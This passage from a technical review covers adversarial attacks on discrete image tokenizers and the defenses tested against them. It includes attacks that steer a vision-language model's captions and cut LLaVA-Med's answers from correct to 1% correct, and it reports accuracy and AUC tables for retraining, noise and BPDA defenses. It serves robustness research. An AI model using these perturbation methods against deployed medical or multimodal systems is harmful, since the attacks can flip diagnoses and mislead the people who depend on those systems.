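| FuseLIP, Imagenette | 93.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| Language model, VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 73.2% | 43.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 8.5% |

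The end-to-end attack reduced both classifiers' accuracy to almost zero with a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. A learned codebook evidently doesn't protect an encoder trained in the ordinary way.

The label-free attack did nearly as well as the end-to-end attack on UniTok classification but much worse in the other two tests. For the language model, this may be partly because it can guess some answers without accurate visual input. The label-free attack only distorts that input, while the end-to-end attack can push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

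In a separate count on ImageNet images at 2/255, the label-free attack changed an average of 118 of FuseLIP's 128 tokens even when it failed to fool the model. FuseLIP's 70.5% therefore does not mean that its tokens stayed the same. A changed token can be harmless because the model may respond similarly to neighbouring codewords, much as it may to neighbouring shades of grey.

Measuring the distance before quantization also made the attack stronger. At 4/255, FuseLIP kept 37.6% accuracy under this version and 49.0% when the attack measured the distance between the quantized vectors. Both versions used the same gradient, but APGD also uses the value of the loss to select the best perturbation, and the distance before quantization reflects small advances that don't change the quantized distance.

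Bhagwatkar and colleagues also showed that an attacker can steer the language model's captions towards a different image or a chosen text. Access to the tokenizer alone was enough to steer them towards a different image.

### Retraining only the encoder

One defense retrains the tokenizer's encoder on perturbed images. For each training image, a label-free attack looks for a perturbation that moves the encoder's output vectors as far as possible. Training then pulls them back towards the vectors that the original encoder gave for the clean image. These targets keep the tokens meaningful to the models that already use them. The codebook and those models stay fixed.

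They did this for one pass through ImageNet, with several training budgets. The table gives average clean accuracy, then accuracy under end-to-end attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The UniTok figures cover three classification datasets, the FuseLIP figures two classification and two retrieval datasets, and the language-model figures three sets of questions:

| Training budget | UniTok | FuseLIP | Language model |
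|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 84.1 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 77.3 / 4.0 / 0.6% | 66.9 / 10.0 / 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4 / 60.3 / 36.0% | 74.6 / 52.1 / 27.0% | 62.5 / 45.2 / 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8 / 65.1 / 50.1% | 72.2 / 55.2 / 38.3% | 59.1 / 47.1 / 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 66.7 / 58.7 / 49.3% | 63.5 / 52.6 / 40.6% | 54.6 / 45.6 / 38.6% |

The gains are large, and they carried over to tasks not used in the retraining. The averages for UniTok somewhat overstate its performance, because Imagenette has only ten easy classes. On the full ImageNet test, retraining at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 67.3% to 58.3%, and the retrained model's accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255 was 23.6%.

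Since the codebook never changed, the improvement must have started with the encoder. The quantizer may still have helped, because once the encoder keeps a vector close to its original position, rounding can remove the remaining difference. The study didn't test the same retrained encoder with and without its quantizer, which would be needed to measure that contribution.

The training attack itself was no reliable guide to robustness. After retraining at 8/255, it changed none of FuseLIP's tokens at either test budget. Yet the end-to-end attack at 4/255 still cut the model's Imagenette accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8%. A model that reads only tokens cannot change its answer unless a token changes, so the label-free attack had missed many harmful perturbations. (The count lists zero changed tokens even for successful attacks, which is impossible unless the model was already wrong on those images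 or there were no such attacks.)

Thermometer encoding had a similar problem, because its models were originally trained and tested with the same weak attack. Here the final classification tests used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one needing no gradient. The reported accuracies are therefore much better evidence than the token counts.

Retraining the encoder took 1.17 seconds per image for the smaller FuseLIP model, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the full system. Full training on Imagenette gave 79.4% accuracy on that dataset at 2/255. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the resulting tokenizer back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on the two retrieval tasks was only 31.8% and 15.2%. One likely reason is that full training also changed the codebook, while FuseLIP had been trained with the original.

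They also reported that retraining on a larger, more varied image collection worked slightly better than retraining on ImageNet. This difference seems to come from a mix-up of models, because the ImageNet figures in the comparison match those given elsewhere for the smaller FuseLIP, while the figures for the other collection match those for the larger one. For the larger model alone, Imagenette accuracy at 2/255 was 69.0% after retraining on ImageNet and 67.0% after retraining on the other collection.

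### Path-dependent failures in medical images

A system can classify the tokens' codewords directly, or it can decode the tokens into a picture and classify that. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, call these the token path and the reconstruction path, and tested both on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and close-ups of skin lesions.

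They chose four tokenizers. VQ-16 has a single learned codebook. UniTok and MedITok use the same design, with eight codebooks, but MedITok was trained on medical images. FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each component of a vector to fixed levels, as simple pixel quantization does with pixel values.

One kind of attack used the diagnosis as a label and followed the gradient through the tokenizer, the decoder and the picture classifier. The other kind needed no labels and pushed each vector over the nearest boundary between codewords, then as far beyond it as possible. As a control, a version of the label-free attack stopped pushing a vector once its token had changed.

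The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the three datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher disease score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is reversed. The budget was 2/255 on inputs scaled from −1 to 1, or 1/255 on the scale used here, which is one step in an 8-bit file.

| Tokenizer and path | No attack | Attack with labels | Label-free attack | Label-free control |
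|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16, reconstruction | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| VQ-16, tokens | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| UniTok, reconstruction | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| UniTok, tokens | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 | 0.886 |
| MedITok, reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.951 |
| MedITok, tokens | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 | 0.868 |
| FSQ, reconstruction | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
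| FSQ, tokens | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.764 |

The attack with labels ruined every reconstruction path but did limited damage to the token paths. For MedITok, the label-free attack harmed the token paths more than reconstruction. Loughzali and colleagues call this path-dependence and conclude that no single score can describe a tokenizer's robustness.

That conclusion is sound, but the surviving scores are weak evidence of how robust the token path is. The attack with labels targeted only the classifier on the reconstruction path, and affected the token path only as a by-product. No attack in the table used labels to fool the token classifier directly. When Bhagwatkar's team ran that kind of attack on UniTok with ordinary photographs, UniTok's accuracy fell to zero.

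Comparing the full attack with the control suggests that the damage depends partly on how far the vectors move. On MedITok, both label-free attacks changed about 99% of the tokens, but the full attack moved the vectors more than twice as far, 50.2 units against 21.6. The token path's AUC was 0.239 under the full attack and 0.868 under the control. On VQ-16, the full attack also moved the vectors about twice as far as the control, 75.3 units against 35.9, yet AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.836 against 0.864. The direction of the movement and the way the classifier uses the vectors presumably matter as well.

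MedITok and UniTok have the same quantizer design, but MedITok was more accurate on clean images and far more fragile under the label-free attack. The difference must come from the learned weights, but these include both the encoder and the codebook, so the comparison does not show which of the two is responsible.

The attack also carried over to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images and uses MedITok as its encoder. Before the attack, the model had answered 99 questions about image type and body region correctly. At a budget of 4/255 on the 0–1 scale, only 1% of those answers stayed correct, compared with 98% under the control attack, although both attacks changed essentially all the tokens. Some diagnoses also changed from healthy to diseased or the reverse.

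### Defenses and BPDA

Loughzali and colleagues tried six defenses: adding noise to the pixels, adding noise at the quantizer and taking a majority vote, retraining the encoder, retraining the decoder, and two combinations of these. Against the label-free attack at 4/255, pixel noise raised the AUC of MedITok's token path from 0.104 to 0.828 but barely helped VQ-16 or FSQ. Retraining the decoder raised the AUC of MedITok's reconstruction path from 0.697 to 0.869, but it couldn't help the token path, which doesn't use the decoder.

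They then used BPDA to attack the retrained encoders, the retrained decoders, and the two combined. On the reconstruction path, AUC had been between 0.858 and 0.996, and it fell to about zero for all three tokenizers with learned codebooks. FSQ kept an AUC between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the datasets. They concluded that the earlier gains came from hidden gradients.

A simpler explanation fits at least as well. The defenses may never have worked against an attack that tries to fool the classifier through the decoder, whether or not the defenses hid any gradients. The earlier test used the label-free attack, which does relatively little harm to the reconstruction path even without a defense. The BPDA test also changed the attacker's objective to fooling the classifier through the decoder, and an attack with that objective had already reduced the undefended systems' accuracy to zero.

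Noise at the quantizer likewise preserved most of the AUC against the label-free attacks but left an AUC of 0.000 against the attack with labels. The noise does provide a certificate, but it is added after the encoder, so the guarantee covers changes to the encoder's output vectors, not to the pixels. Certified predictions can also be wrong. For FSQ, at least 98% of the predictions on two datasets were certifiable, but accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than chance.

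Retraining the encoder failed here, although it had worked for UniTok and FuseLIP. An obvious difference is the amount of training. The medical study used 128 images per dataset and a stored set of adversarial examples, whereas Bhagwatkar's team used about 1.3 million images and generated new perturbations as the encoder changed. The medical result is therefore evidence against small-scale retraining, but not against adversarial training of encoders in general.

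### Codebooks as filters and as a source of training images

Other recent work reports that learned codebooks filter out perturbations. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of a discrete and a continuous model, using radio signals. An autoencoder with a codebook kept accuracy above 95% under PGD for small to medium perturbations, while a continuous one fell to 54% at ε = 0.1. This suggests that a quantizer can help on some data, though the comparison is fair only if the attack on the discrete model was strong.

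*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a vision-language model's features from discrete codes and reports better robustness than competing methods across 15 datasets. The method also includes adversarial training, so it is unclear from the overall gain how much the codes contribute.

*PureVQ-GAN* (2025) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker plants altered images in the training data. It cleans each image by passing it through a codebook and a decoder. This is meant to work because an attacker cannot precisely control which codewords the quantizer selects. The caption attacks on UniTok cast doubt on this, because they moved the encoder's vectors close enough to those of a chosen image to change the caption.

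Codebooks may also help with natural changes in images, such as unusual styles or poor weather. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) adds discrete tokens to the input of a vision transformer so that the model relies less on local texture. Resisting an attacker is a different goal, because an attacker can search for the worst possible change.

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) uses a codebook only to create training images. The paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy in ordinary adversarial training to perturbed images being unlike natural ones. Its method passes each training image through VQGAN, a tokenizer with a decoder, and computes the classifier's loss gradient on the reconstructed image. It adds a multiple of this gradient to the original image, passes the result through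 VQGAN again, and trains the classifier on the output. The decoder turns the perturbation into more natural-looking changes to parts of the image.

With this training, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 76.13% to 76.52%, and its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 12.19% to 30.66%. Mao and colleagues also found gains under AutoAttack, at budgets of at most 1/255. The trained network takes ordinary pixels as input, so no quantizer blocks an attacker's access to its gradients. Keeping VQGAN in front of the network at test time raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method to 55.4%, but it lowered clean accuracy to 74.8% and made the network slower, so Mao and colleagues left it out.
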